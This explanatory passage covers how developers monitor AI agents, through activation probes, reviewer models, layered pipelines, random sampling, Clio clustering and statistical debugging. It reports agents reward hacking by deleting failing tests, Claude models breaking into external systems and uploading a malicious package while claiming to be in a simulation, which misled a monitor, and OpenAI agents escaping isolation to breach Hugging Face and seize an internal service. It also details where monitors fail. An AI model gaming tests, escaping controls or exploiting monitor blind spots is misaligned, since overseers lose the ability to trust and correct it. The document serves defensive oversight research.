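Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes such a pattern for reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task in a way that its designers did not intend. Deleting the failing refund test would be an example. Goodfire, which sells tools for examining the inside of models, found the pattern with a simple calculation on synthetic examples of code:

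```
direction = average activation in cheating examples
            - average activation in honest examples

score     = activation · direction
```

The dot means multiplying the two lists of numbers position by position and adding up the results. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. Suppose the cheating examples average (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and the honest ones average (0.1, 0.3, 0.4). Subtracting the honest average from the cheating average gives the direction (0.8, -0.1, 0.1). The cheating average scores 0.75 and the honest average scores 0.09, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 0.42.

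| New session | Activation | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.4, 0.3) | 0.64 - 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.63 | Flag |
| B | (0.2, 0.1, 0.6) | 0.16 - 0.01 + 0.06 = 0.21 | No flag |

Running a probe takes very little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token performs roughly 200 billion operations for each token, and a probe on an activation of 10,000 numbers adds about 20,000. A second model of the same size would have to process the whole session again.

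To check what the signal represented, Goodfire looked for the internet texts that activated it most. One was about computer makers who design machines to be fast only during speed tests. Another was about an image-conversion program that hid information for itself in its output. These texts share little with the synthetic code except the idea of gaming a measure, which is good evidence that the signal reflects that idea. But both texts only discuss cheating, so a probe built on the signal might also react to a user who wants help with an essay on exam fraud.

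Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that reviewer models missed when reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), and that the probes worked well on data outside their training set. But the test conditions were far from ordinary use, since between 50% and 96% of runs contained reward hacking across three open models and three sets of agent tasks. These rates are high partly because the definition is broad and includes copying a solution from memory when told to work it out. False alarms are a much bigger problem in a log where one session in ten thousand contains the behavior.

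A probe for cheating would also do little to catch honest mistakes. When ChatGPT wrote the macro that wiped a user's data, its activations may have contained nothing resembling an intention to cheat. Only someone who runs the model can read its activations, so a company that builds a product on another developer's model usually can't use probes.

### Reviewer models

A reviewer model reads the whole session, so it can find problems that don't show up in any single line of the log. In one of Sheahan's cases, the assistant ended eight consecutive messages with the same offer to continue instead of taking the obvious next step, though any one of those offers would have been fine on its own.

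Reviewing conversations well takes a capable model. Sheahan tested three OpenAI models on a mix of real conversations and failures people provoked on purpose, with problems more common than they are in practice. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 better than o1, at both finding real problems without false alarms and matching human experts' severity scores. Most of the improvement came from higher recall. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, was not good enough for this kind of audit, so models have only recently become capable of it.

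Reviewer models are expensive to run. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR, which evaluates AI models, spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments when it investigated the Hugging Face incident. That is about $300 per transcript, although the transcripts were exceptionally long and METR did much more than flag them. Goodfire, which has an interest in the comparison, considers reviewer models too slow and "prohibitively expensive" for monitoring at scale.

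A reviewer can also believe what it reads. Anthropic had a chance to study this after four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Afterwards Anthropic tested how its various monitors would have handled the three incidents that it had examined in depth:

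| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| New live monitors that can block actions | Catch these behaviors reliably |
| Classifiers for cyberattacks, from Claude Fable 5 | Would have blocked all three |
| Classifiers for dangerous autonomous actions, from products such as Claude Code | Would have blocked two |
| New monitors that read the chain of thought after the event | Missed one, caught the others |

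The last group missed the incident that worried Anthropic most. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence to the contrary, and the monitor accepted this and concluded that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic's staff had made a similar mistake in their first public account, in July, which relied on what the models had written about their beliefs. Anthropic later said that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

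Separate copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognize a real system when they saw each tool output on its own. This suggests having at least one reviewer judge the actions and their results without reading the agent's explanation. The explanation is still useful, because models often write openly that they are about to do something they shouldn't. Three incidents are too few to show which type of monitor is best, particularly as Anthropic already knew what the monitors should find.

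A reviewer may share the weaknesses of the model it reviews, especially if the two are versions of the same model. To address this, OpenAI has used its most capable models as reviewers but has had several models, including older ones, look at each session.

### From one reviewer to several layers

OpenAI has described its monitoring of its own agents twice. The first account, from March 2026, covered coding agents used by its employees. GPT-5.4 Thinking, then one of the company's most powerful models, reviewed 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local setups. AiNews presented the system as an early case of a company using AI to monitor AI in production. For each session, the reviewing model could read everything the agent had seen and done, along with its reasoning, and the more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. The system raised alerts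 of moderate severity but none at the highest level, and OpenAI said it had found no sabotage and no scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals.

By October the design had changed. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) sets out a sequence of layers in which the cheapest method comes first and people come last. OpenAI does not use the invented refund case, but it is a convenient way to see what each layer can contribute:

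1. Activation probes (layer 0) score the agent's activations. While the agent is deleting the failing test, the score for cheating rises above the threshold.
2. A reviewer model (layer 1) reads the session. It notices that the user asked for a bug fix, that the agent removed the test for that bug, and that the closing message does not mention this.
3. An investigative agent (layer 2) can look for evidence outside the log that the reviewer received. It might open the old test file to see whether the test was obsolete, or check whether the project's instructions allow agents to remove tests.
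4. An automated investigation (layer 3) follows. One useful task at this point would be to find out whether other sessions show the same behavior.
5. A person decides what to do.

The main advantage is that far fewer sessions reach the expensive steps. Say there are a million sessions a day, a review costs 10 cents, and the probes flag 1% of them. Reviewing every session would cost $100,000 a day, and reviewing only the flagged ones would cost $1,000. Cost probably explains much of the change. A company can more easily afford a thorough reader for its employees' coding sessions than for every agent it trains, tests or runs.

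Running the layers in sequence lowers recall, because a case that one layer drops never reaches the next. If the probes catch 80% of the real cases, the reviewer catches 90% of those, and the investigative agent catches 95% of those the reviewer passes on, only about 68% get through all three. Adding more layers after the probes makes the alerts more trustworthy, but it cannot recover the 20% that the probes missed.

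OpenAI tests the system by running its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people or models deliberately try to make the monitors fail. Recorded incidents, like employee reports, are limited to problems that somebody has already discovered. Audits of current traffic can also find problems that nobody has reported.

### Reviewing a random share of everything else

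OpenAI also sends its reviewer model a random sample, reportedly 5%, of the activity that the probes do not flag. Without this sample, OpenAI could not tell how much the probes miss.

In the example of a million sessions, the probes flag 10,000, and the reviewer judges 300 of these to be real cases. The flagged sessions can't show how many cases the probes missed, so the reviewer also checks a 5% sample of the other 990,000, which is 49,500 sessions. If the reviewer finds 10 real cases in that sample, the probes have probably missed about 200 in total, since the sample contains one in 20 unflagged sessions. Their estimated recall is then 300 out of 500, or 60%.

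The estimate is rough because finding 10 cases is consistent with anywhere from about 100 to 370 missed ones, so true recall could be as low as 45% or as high as 76%. The estimate also counts only cases the reviewer recognizes, so any that both the reviewer and the probes miss are left out of both the caught and missed totals. In this example, the sample costs $4,950 a day, compared with $1,000 for the flagged sessions.

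The sample can also reveal kinds of misbehavior that no probe was built to detect. Each case has a 5% chance of being sampled, so the chance of including at least one of n cases is 1 - 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% for 14 cases and 95% for 59. A new kind of misbehavior that appears in dozens of sessions is therefore very likely to turn up in the sample soon. If the reviewer recognizes it, the developer can use the examples to train a new probe.

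Crash reporting has a close counterpart in GWP-ASan, a Google tool that runs in Chrome and Android and looks for memory errors, many of which do not cause an immediate crash. For example, a program may keep using memory it has already released, overwrite other data there, and crash much later in an unrelated function, or never. AddressSanitizer, the tool whose reports Herter and colleagues used to group fuzzing crashes, catches such errors immediately by checking every memory access. But it roughly doubles a program's running time, so vendors use it for testing and not on customers' machines.

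GWP-ASan checks a small random sample of a program's memory allocations. It places each sampled allocation beside an area that the program may not touch, and locks the allocation as soon as the program frees it. Any later use crashes the program immediately. The resulting report contains the stack traces for the allocation, the free and the misuse, so a programmer gets an exact description of an error that would otherwise have been silent.

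The tool can miss nearly everything on any one machine and still catch errors, because so many machines run it. If it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a certain error each time it occurs, and the error occurs 10,000 times a day across all users, the chance of catching it at least once a day is over 99.99%. The same reasoning supports checking only a sample of conversations.

Sampling conversations differs from GWP-ASan in two important ways. A program that touches locked memory has made an error by definition, so GWP-ASan needs no judgment, while a reviewer's verdict on a conversation may be wrong. The vendor also sees nothing from machines where the sampled memory was used correctly, whereas a model has to read thousands of harmless conversations in full, which raises privacy questions.

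Sampling is also a weak defense against harm that a single session can cause. A 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing any one disastrous session that the probes did not flag.

### Anthropic's two searches

Developers can also search old logs when they learn of a new kind of failure, much as Mozilla reprocesses stored crash reports after changing its rules. Anthropic did this twice in 2026 while investigating the break-ins by Claude. Both searches covered transcripts from Anthropic's own testing and training of its models, not customers' conversations.

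The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. To get results out quickly, the company relied on AI agents to search them. The agents found three incidents, which Anthropic made public on July 30, but they missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also turned out to have internet access. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and found a fourth incident in that set. The incident dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

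Anthropic's second search was much broader, covering about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with training environments, logs of subagents (agents given part of a job by another agent), and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Goodfire calculates that even at a couple of thousand tokens per transcript, reading them all would be like reading *War and Peace* more than a million times.

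The search first selected transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify computers on the internet). Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million selected transcripts, about 1.9% of the total. This process found the same four incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

The two stages resemble OpenAI's layers, with a text search in place of the probes. This simple search suits its purpose well, because it is hard to attack a system on the internet without an address appearing somewhere in the log. But an agent that deleted tests or damaged files inside its own test environment would usually leave no such address. The search is therefore good evidence that there were few serious incidents involving the internet, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehavior.

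### Activity outside the monitors' reach

The first search failed because of which transcripts it left out, and the Hugging Face breach involved a similar gap in OpenAI's monitoring. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws when the agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for solutions to their tasks. OpenAI was already running monitors that read the chain of thought, but not on these evaluations. According to OpenAI, the monitors covered many of its frontier training runs and "a significant majority" of internal coding agent use, a more modest claim than the 99.9% it had given in March.

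OpenAI estimates that its monitoring system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, since the agents discussed what they were doing freely in their reasoning. However, it applies to the August version of the system, after OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitor better at recognizing these behaviors. The early July version might have done worse.

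The company had switched off some safeguards because a classifier that blocks cyberattacks would make it impossible to measure how good a model is at them. But a monitor that only reads the log and alerts a person could have run without affecting the scores.

Even without those monitors, OpenAI had several warnings, according to its technical report on the incident. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and also saw some forbidden internet access. On June 27, a security tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an evaluation in which agents were using that message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service. After discovering that agents had taken control of the service, responders repaired the damage and let the evaluations resume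 on July 7. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that agents were communicating with one another, or what that implied, and the agents were back on the internet on July 8.

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts at a task) and all evaluations in which they can use tools. For its more powerful Astra models, the requirement also covers everything they do with tools. The requirement would have covered the July evaluations.

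Crash reporting has less trouble with coverage because Windows Error Reporting is part of the operating system and can report crashes even in programs whose developers never thought about crash reports. Language models have no such common layer. Employees may start a model from a training run, an evaluation or a script on their own computer, and somebody has to connect the monitor to each of these.

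## Can conversations be grouped by cause, as crashes are?

Conversations have no stack trace to group them by, and the same fault can appear in many wordings and languages. For example, deleting a failing test and weakening it may have the same root cause but leave quite different logs.

A failure may also become visible far from its origin. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that an agent's early bad decision may have no visible consequences until many steps later. GWP-ASan can catch a memory error long before the crash because the error breaks a fixed rule, but there is usually no such rule for detecting when a conversation goes wrong.

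### Topic, behavior and trigger

A developer can group conversations by topic (what the user wanted), by behavior (what the model did wrong) or by trigger (the circumstances in which it went wrong). Six invented cases show how much this choice matters:

| Case | What happened | Topic | Behavior | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The payment tool returns an error, but the agent tells a shop owner that it has refunded a customer | Online shop | Reports work it did not do | Tool error |
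| B | Hundreds of messages into a session, the agent deletes product photos that the owner had asked it to keep | Online shop | Deletes data | Long session |
| C | A traveler asks the agent to "sort out the hotel". It only compares prices but says that it has booked a room | Travel | Reports work it did not do | Vague request |
| D | A timetable search fails, and the agent makes up a departure time | Travel | Invents a fact | Tool error |
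| E | A teacher asks the agent to "tidy up the grades", and it deletes the older ones | School | Deletes data | Vague request |
| F | Hundreds of messages into a tutoring session, the agent makes up a quotation from the textbook | School | Invents a fact | Long session |

The groups are completely different each time:

| Basis | Groups |
|---|---|
| Topic | A and B, C and D, E and F |
| Behavior | A and C, B and E, D and F |
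| Trigger | A and D, B and F, C and E |

Grouping by topic shows which users have problems, but A and B have little in common apart from the shop, so one fix is unlikely to help both. Grouping by behavior helps with detection, because a reviewer model can look for A and C with the same written criteria. Grouping by trigger probably comes closest to grouping by cause. If the model handles failed tool calls badly, one change to its training might prevent both A and D. But failures with the same trigger can still have different causes. B and F both happened late in long sessions, but the agent may have forgotten an instruction in one and run out of reliable information in the other.

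Real failures also recur across topics. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) examined 900 agent logs and found the same four patterns across model families and task types. Agents acted before checking the facts, replaced missing items with plausible alternatives, drew wrong conclusions from irrelevant data, and broke down under heavy load. However, this list mixes behaviors, such as replacing a missing item, with triggers, such as irrelevant data, which could lead to several different behaviors. A triage team would do better to record the two separately.

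### How Clio builds its clusters

Anthropic built a system called Clio to find out how people use its Claude models without having staff read their conversations. It works in five steps, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain:

1. Extract facets. A facet is a short answer to a set question about a conversation, such as what the user wanted or what language they used. A program can compute simple facets, such as the number of turns, and a small, cheap model writes the others.
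2. Turn a facet into a vector. As in the learned methods for stack traces, a model computes an embedding of each answer, here a list of 768 numbers.
3. Cluster the vectors with a method called k-means. The program picks k provisional centers and assigns every conversation to the nearest one. It then moves each center to the average of its members and repeats the process until the clusters settle. Anthropic sets k according to the amount of data, and it can run to many thousands.
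4. Name the clusters. Claude reads 50 random summaries from a cluster, along with the 50 closest summaries outside it, and writes a name and a two-sentence description that distinguish the cluster from its neighbors.
5. Build a hierarchy. Claude proposes broader categories, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to the category that fits best, and renames the categories according to what ended up in them. It works on about 40 clusters at a time because the full list may be too long for it to read at once.

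The fifth step repeats until there are few enough categories at the top. The number of clusters shrinks by the same factor at each level:

```
factor = (top-level clusters / base-level clusters)^(1/(L-1))
```

L is the number of levels. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top categories and three levels, the factor is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1, so the middle level has 100 categories. Analysts can browse the result as a tree or map and color it by another facet, for example to see which clusters contain many refusals.

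Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running Clio on 100,000 conversations would cost about $49 at 2024 prices, including $45 for extracting facets.

Clio's groups depend largely on the question behind the facet. If the question is what task the user wanted, the refund session is summarized as something like "fix a rounding bug in refund code" and grouped with thousands of harmless programming sessions. If the question is what the assistant did against the user's wishes, the summary might be "deleted a failing test and reported success", and the session would be grouped with others in which agents did the same. The published examples mostly use the first kind of question, since Anthropic wanted to know how people use Claude.

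### How accurate the clusters are

Anthropic's staff checked each step by hand, on random conversations and on ones that its safety tools had flagged. They also tested the whole system on synthetic conversations with known topics.

| What Anthropic checked | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the summary match the conversation? | 200 conversations | 96% accurate |
| Does the cluster's title match its contents? | 183 clusters | 99% accurate for random conversations, 96% for flagged ones |
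| Does the conversation belong in its cluster? | 5,904 assignments | About 3% per cluster did not clearly belong |
| Do the broader categories' titles match their contents? | 1,094 assignments | 97% accurate |
| Does Clio recover known ordinary topics? | 19,476 synthetic conversations | 94% accurate |
| Does Clio recover known harmful topics? | 19,488 synthetic conversations | 84% accurate |

For the synthetic tests, Claude wrote conversations in 15 languages. The ordinary ones covered 20 broad topics. Clio summarized and clustered them without knowing the topics, then matched each cluster to one of the 20. Accuracy was above 92% in every language, compared with 5% for random guessing. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the lower result on harmful topics partly to Claude's evasiveness, which may have spoiled both the test conversations and the summaries, and partly to overlap between the topics.

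These are good results for grouping by topic, but they are much weaker evidence about grouping by behavior or cause, which the synthetic tests did not attempt. The topics were also large, averaging about 1,000 conversations each, so the tests do not show how the method would handle a behavior that occurs 20 times. Claude wrote the test conversations, which are probably tidier than real ones. In the manual check, the most common mistake was leaving out some of the user's requests when summarizing long conversations on several topics. This could matter more for agent sessions, which are often long and varied.

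### Coordinated abuse and classifier errors

Grouping can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Clio found a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. In several of these schemes, the format varied enough that a simple text search would miss them.

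These are cases of misuse, but the same approach could reveal misbehavior that looks trivial in isolation. An agent that buys a slightly more expensive product than necessary may have had a good reason. But if a thousand agents all prefer the same seller, the developer should find out why.

Anthropic also used Clio to find mistakes in its safety classifiers. Claude scored conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and analysts compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations the classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and where they disagreed, one of them was probably wrong. The classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and job applications, perhaps because applications contain so much personal information. They often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation.

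This is a useful way to look for errors because it turns thousands of disagreements into a few patterns that a person can check. It can't find errors that the scores and the classifiers share. Claude's scores had a high rank correlation with human scores (0.84), but the comparison covered only 200 conversations.

### Summaries of summaries

In October 2024 Anthropic launched a version of Claude that could operate a computer by clicking and typing. A request to click a button might come from someone testing a website, or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. Individual sessions from the two could look the same, so Anthropic needed a way to judge many sessions together.

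Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described the company's solution in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025). A model first condenses each interaction, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, into a summary of a few hundred tokens. The summary covers what the user seemed to want and what happened in the real world. A model then reads up to hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It also assigns a harm tier, which helps determine what staff review, and cites the interactions that support its conclusions so that a person can check them.

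Staff compared summaries with the original interactions and judged 96% to be accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98% to be complete enough. The reports on individual users were harder to test because they contain more interpretation. Reviewers read the cited interactions and a random sample of others, and found the reports highly reliable, though Anthropic gives no figure.

The model had instructions to flag the known harms on a list and anything else that was plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not specifically cover. A classifier trained only on the listed harms might have missed these attempts.

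Grouping by user works well for misuse, since one person's sessions may share a purpose, but less well for misbehavior. A model fault that affects a thousand users once each appears as one odd session in each of a thousand reports. Clio groups conversations across users, so it would have a better chance of putting those sessions together if the facet describes the fault.

### Grouping failures in agent logs

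More recent methods try to group failed agent runs by what went wrong. The simplest approach is to use a fixed list of categories. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), for example, sorts failures by whether they appear in the agent's reasoning, the order of its steps or its actions. A fixed list makes results easy to compare, but it has no place for a failure nobody anticipated. Sorting by where a failure appears can also miss its cause, because one wrong step can lead to others.

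*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (2026) lets the list grow. A model reads a failed run, states the most likely mechanism and compares it with the descriptions of all existing clusters. If one fits, the model adds the run to that cluster and can improve the cluster's name. Otherwise it creates a new cluster. JetBrains' crash system also assigns each report to an old category or starts a new one, but it compares recorded function names. The paper's method relies on a model's guess about the mechanism, so a wrong guess puts the run in the wrong group.

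Testing each guess on many other runs can reduce this risk. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI that separates proposing patterns from testing them. "Scouts", AI agents, read a sample of logs and propose patterns. "Investigators" then take one pattern each, check every log for it and compare successful runs with failed ones. The final report includes only patterns that an investigator has confirmed, with a count and examples for each.

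In one finding, the agent used Python to help answer difficult exam questions. In 94 of the 112 wrong answers that used Python, the code implemented the wrong mathematics but ran without an error, so a crash reporter would not have recorded those 94. The 112 matches the recorded results, but the 94 depends on a model's judgment of what went wrong.

Manglik and colleagues tested whether such reports help people. Twelve engineers tried to improve the software around an agent that edits spreadsheets. The agent originally passed 27% of the test tasks. It passed an average of 57% after engineers used a report from this system, and 43% after others used one from a simpler team of agents. On longer professional tasks, another 16 engineers made almost no improvement with either report. Everyone in a group received the same report, so the difference may partly be due to one system happening to produce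 a good report and the other a weaker one.

The system is also expensive. A run on about 250 logs cost $44 on average, or roughly 18 cents per log, compared with about 0.05 cents per conversation for Clio. That is affordable for a few hundred selected failures but not for millions of ordinary sessions.

### Why rare behaviors vanish in large clusters

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. For example, suppose a developer sorts a million sessions into 1,000 clusters by topic, and the agent deleted a failing test in 50 of the sessions. Those 50 sessions are spread across ten programming clusters, with five in each of those clusters among about 1,000 sessions.

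K-means is unlikely to separate them, since five sessions barely affect the average of 1,000. The cluster's name won't mention them either. Claude sees 50 random summaries from the cluster, and the chance that these include any of the five is about 23%. Even then, Claude's instructions are to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, not just one or two. Privacy rules can remove rare behaviors altogether, because Clio normally discards clusters that come from too few accounts. Anthropic lifts this rule for safety investigations.

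Increasing k makes the clusters smaller, but if the facet describes the topic, it mainly divides the conversations into narrower topics. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because people could use them to estimate how much coordinated activity could escape notice.

A better remedy is to cluster only the flagged sessions. If detectors flag 10,000 of the million sessions, including 40 of the 50 deletions, the share of deletions rises from 0.005% to 0.4%. If a reviewer model then narrows the 10,000 to 300 likely cases and keeps all 40 deletions, their share rises to 13%, which is hard to overlook. However, clustering cannot recover the ten deletions that the detectors missed.

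The developer should also describe the behavior rather than the topic, because even among the 300 likely cases, a topic facet would separate a deleted refund test from a deleted login test. Comparing the failures with similar sessions that went well also helps. After clustering a model's wrong answers, *ProbeLLM* (2026) pairs failures at the edge of a cluster with the most similar questions that the model answered correctly, so that the description covers both the weakness and its limits. For deleted tests, such a comparison might show that the agent deletes a test only after several failed repairs.

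Finally, the developer should keep outliers. K-means assigns every session to a cluster, however poorly it fits. ProbeLLM instead uses HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and leaves isolated cases outside them. When a model sorts sessions into named categories, an "other" category can hold the outliers, and *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends asking the model to explain each case it puts there. Somebody then has to read the outliers. Microsoft could treat a crash report that was alone in its bucket as a sorting error, but a model developer can't dismiss a lone case, because a single session may do serious harm.

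### A weekly review at a maternal health service

A small service can combine several of these ideas without elaborate software. MATRI is a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and newborn care for WhatsApp users in India, in English, Hindi and Assamese. In *MATRI*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a weekly review that has run since the service launched in January 2026.

Reviewers first filter the week's interactions and remove duplicates, then separate real questions from greetings and acknowledgments. For each remaining turn, they consider its form (a complete question, a fragment or a reply to a prompt) and its broad topic. They also look at safety behavior, including emergencies the chatbot may have missed and times it sent someone to a doctor unnecessarily. They review technical problems separately, including calculation errors, poor search results and failures to use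 what the user had said earlier. The reviewers note recurring patterns, pick examples and recommend changes.

Because the review labels topic, behavior and technical problems separately, reviewers can see whether missed emergencies tend to occur with a particular topic or technical problem. Several missed emergencies on different topics might all follow a failure to use the earlier conversation. Jha and colleagues changed the review as they discovered new kinds of failure, instead of using a fixed list. They do not use the review to estimate how often the chatbot fails, and removing duplicates would distort such an estimate because ten identical failures would count as one.

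The method depends on a modest volume of messages. The randomized part of the deployment produced about 46,000 substantive messages to MATRI over several months, while the largest chatbots receive billions of messages a day.

### Statistical debugging

Grouping similar failures, even perfectly, does not explain why they happened. A developer can look for a cause by checking which conditions are more common in failed sessions than in successful ones. Programmers have done this with software since at least 2005, when *Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, by Liblit, Naik and colleagues, presented a method for programs with several unknown bugs.

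They added thousands of small checks to each program, such as whether a function had returned a negative number. To keep the program fast, only a random sample of the checks ran each time. Each run produced a report that recorded whether the run had failed and which conditions had been true. For every condition P, the method then calculates:

```
Failure(P)  = failed runs where P was true / all runs where P was true

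Context(P)  = failed runs where the program checked P
              / all runs where the program checked P

Increase(P) = Failure(P) - Context(P)
```

Failure(P) is the risk of failure when P is true, and Context(P) is the risk when the program merely reaches the point where it checks P. The difference is the extra risk that goes with P being true. An invented piece of code shows why the subtraction is necessary:

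```
1  customer = find(name)
2  if customer is missing:
3      discount = 0
4      print address of customer
```

Line 4 crashes because a missing customer has no address. Suppose 1,000 runs reach line 2 and the customer is missing in 20 of them. All 20 crash, and 10 other runs crash because of an unrelated bug.

| Condition | Failure(P) | Context(P) | Increase(P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer is missing (checked at line 2) | 20/20 = 1 | 30/1,000 = 0.03 | 0.97 |
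| The discount is 0 (checked at line 3) | 20/20 = 1 | 20/20 = 1 | 0 |

Both conditions are true in every run that crashes at line 4, but the discount is irrelevant because any run that reaches line 3 will crash whatever the discount is. Subtracting Context(P) removes this false lead.

The method keeps a condition only if the 95% confidence interval for its Increase is entirely above zero. It ranks the remaining conditions by a score that is high only when both the Increase and the number of failures are high. It then selects the top condition, discards every run in which that condition was true, as if the bug had been fixed, and ranks the remaining conditions again. For the music player Rhythmbox, the confidence interval test reduced 857,384 conditions to 537, and the repeated ranking reduced those to 15.

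Liblit and colleagues also put nine known bugs into a program that detects plagiarism. Two of them never caused a failure in the tests. The method found a strong predictor for each of the other seven, and between 10 and 40 failed runs per bug were enough.

This approach is promising for conversations because it needs only a set of conditions and a record of whether each run failed, not a crash or a stack trace. One of the seven bugs in the study only produced wrong output, and the researchers identified the failed runs by comparing the output with that of a correct version. Stack traces would have been useful for only about half the bugs.

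### Applying it to conversations

For a language model, the conditions can be session attributes, such as the model version, the length, the language or the tools the agent used. A reviewer model can supply the labels.

Say P means that a tool returned an error. The developer can check this only in sessions where the agent used a tool. There are a million of these, with 500 failures. A tool returned an error in 100,000 of them, and 300 of those sessions failed:

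```
Failure(P)  = 300 / 100,000   = 0.0030   (30 per 10,000)
Context(P)  = 500 / 1,000,000 = 0.0005   (5 per 10,000)
Increase(P) = 0.0030 - 0.0005 = 0.0025
```

Failures are six times as common after a tool error as in tool-using sessions overall, so a tool error is a strong clue even though its Increase is only 0.0025, compared with 0.97 for the missing customer. When failures are rare, the ratio of the two risks is easier to interpret than the difference. The small difference also means that a tool error is far from sufficient to cause a failure, since 99.7% of the sessions that had one went fine.

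*From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (2026) uses a similar measure for agents, the probability that a whole task fails given an error at a particular step. This corresponds to Failure(P) and has the weakness shown in the discount example. An error message that appears only in runs that were already going to fail will get a high score even though it didn't cause the failures.

Context(P) cannot always remove such false leads from conversations. A program's code determines when a check happens, so the method can compare runs that reached the same point, but many attributes of a conversation have no such point. For example, users often complain after a failure, so "the user complained" would have a high Increase even though the failure caused the complaint.

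Searching through many attributes also produces coincidences. Suppose an irrelevant attribute occurs in 1,000 sessions, where the normal failure rate would produce 0.5 failures on average. The chance of seeing three or more failures is still 1.4%, so if a developer tests 500 attributes like this, about seven will look suspicious by chance. The developer should therefore check the best candidates on new sessions.

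The choice of conditions may matter more than the formula. Manglik and colleagues applied Liblit's method to agent logs, using tool calls, error messages and short pieces of text as the conditions. AI judges compared the resulting reports with those of other systems and preferred the other systems' reports nearly every time. The comparison was somewhat unfair to Liblit's method, because the judges looked for explanations and suggested fixes, while the method produces a ranked list. But the raw text of a log is probably a poor source of conditions, for the same reason that keyword rules are poor detectors. The investigators in Insights Generator also compare failed and successful runs, but they use conditions that a model formulated, such as whether the code implements the right mathematics.

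### Where confounding spoils the inference

A condition can be more common in failed sessions without contributing to the failures, because both depend on something else. Statisticians call this confounding. In the following invented example, a developer compares two versions of a model that are equally reliable:

| Type of session | New version: failures / sessions | Old version: failures / sessions | Failures per 10,000 with either version |
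|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 240 / 80,000 | 60 / 20,000 | 30 |
| Ordinary chat | 2 / 20,000 | 8 / 80,000 | 1 |
| All | 242 / 100,000 | 68 / 100,000 | New: 24.2, old: 6.8 |

The new version seems more than three times as likely to fail, with an Increase of about 0.0009, only because programmers switched to it first and coding sessions fail more often. Going back to the old version would not prevent any failures.

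Session length causes a similar problem. If every message has the same small chance of going wrong, a session with 100 messages will fail about ten times as often as one with 10. Length therefore predicts almost every kind of failure without helping to explain any of them. Liblit and colleagues saw the same problem with long command lines, which turned on more of the program's options and so made crashes from many different bugs more likely. They called such conditions "super-bug predictors" and found them useless for isolating individual bugs. To correct for length, the developer can count failures per message or compare only sessions of similar length.

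The labels can introduce a further bias. Anthropic's classifiers tended to flag Dungeons & Dragons statistics, so in an analysis based on those flags, game terms such as "paladin" would appear to greatly increase the risk of harm because of a fault in the classifiers, not the model.

If the developer knows about the confounder, they can compare groups that match on it, as in the first two rows of the table. Random assignment also protects against confounders that nobody has thought of. Jha and colleagues randomly assigned about 30,000 users to MATRI or to an older question-answering system, so any large difference between the groups would almost certainly be due to the system. The developer still has to choose the right measure. Users of MATRI sent 57% more messages, so at the same error rate per message they would have seen 57% more errors per person.

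A developer can also test a suspected cause directly. *TRUE* (2026) does this for reasoning problems by adding the suspected difficulty to problems a model had solved and removing it from problems it had failed. For the tool errors, the developer could replay successful sessions with an artificial error and failed sessions without the error. If the error contributes to the failures, adding it should make them more common and removing it should make them less common.

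## How many alarms are false, and how common is the behavior?

When a behavior is rare, a detector usually raises more false alarms than there are real cases, because a log contains so many harmless sessions that even a small error rate produces many false flags. To measure how often a model misbehaves, or to compare failure rates, a developer therefore has to estimate how many flags are false and how many real cases the detector missed.

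### Why most flags are false

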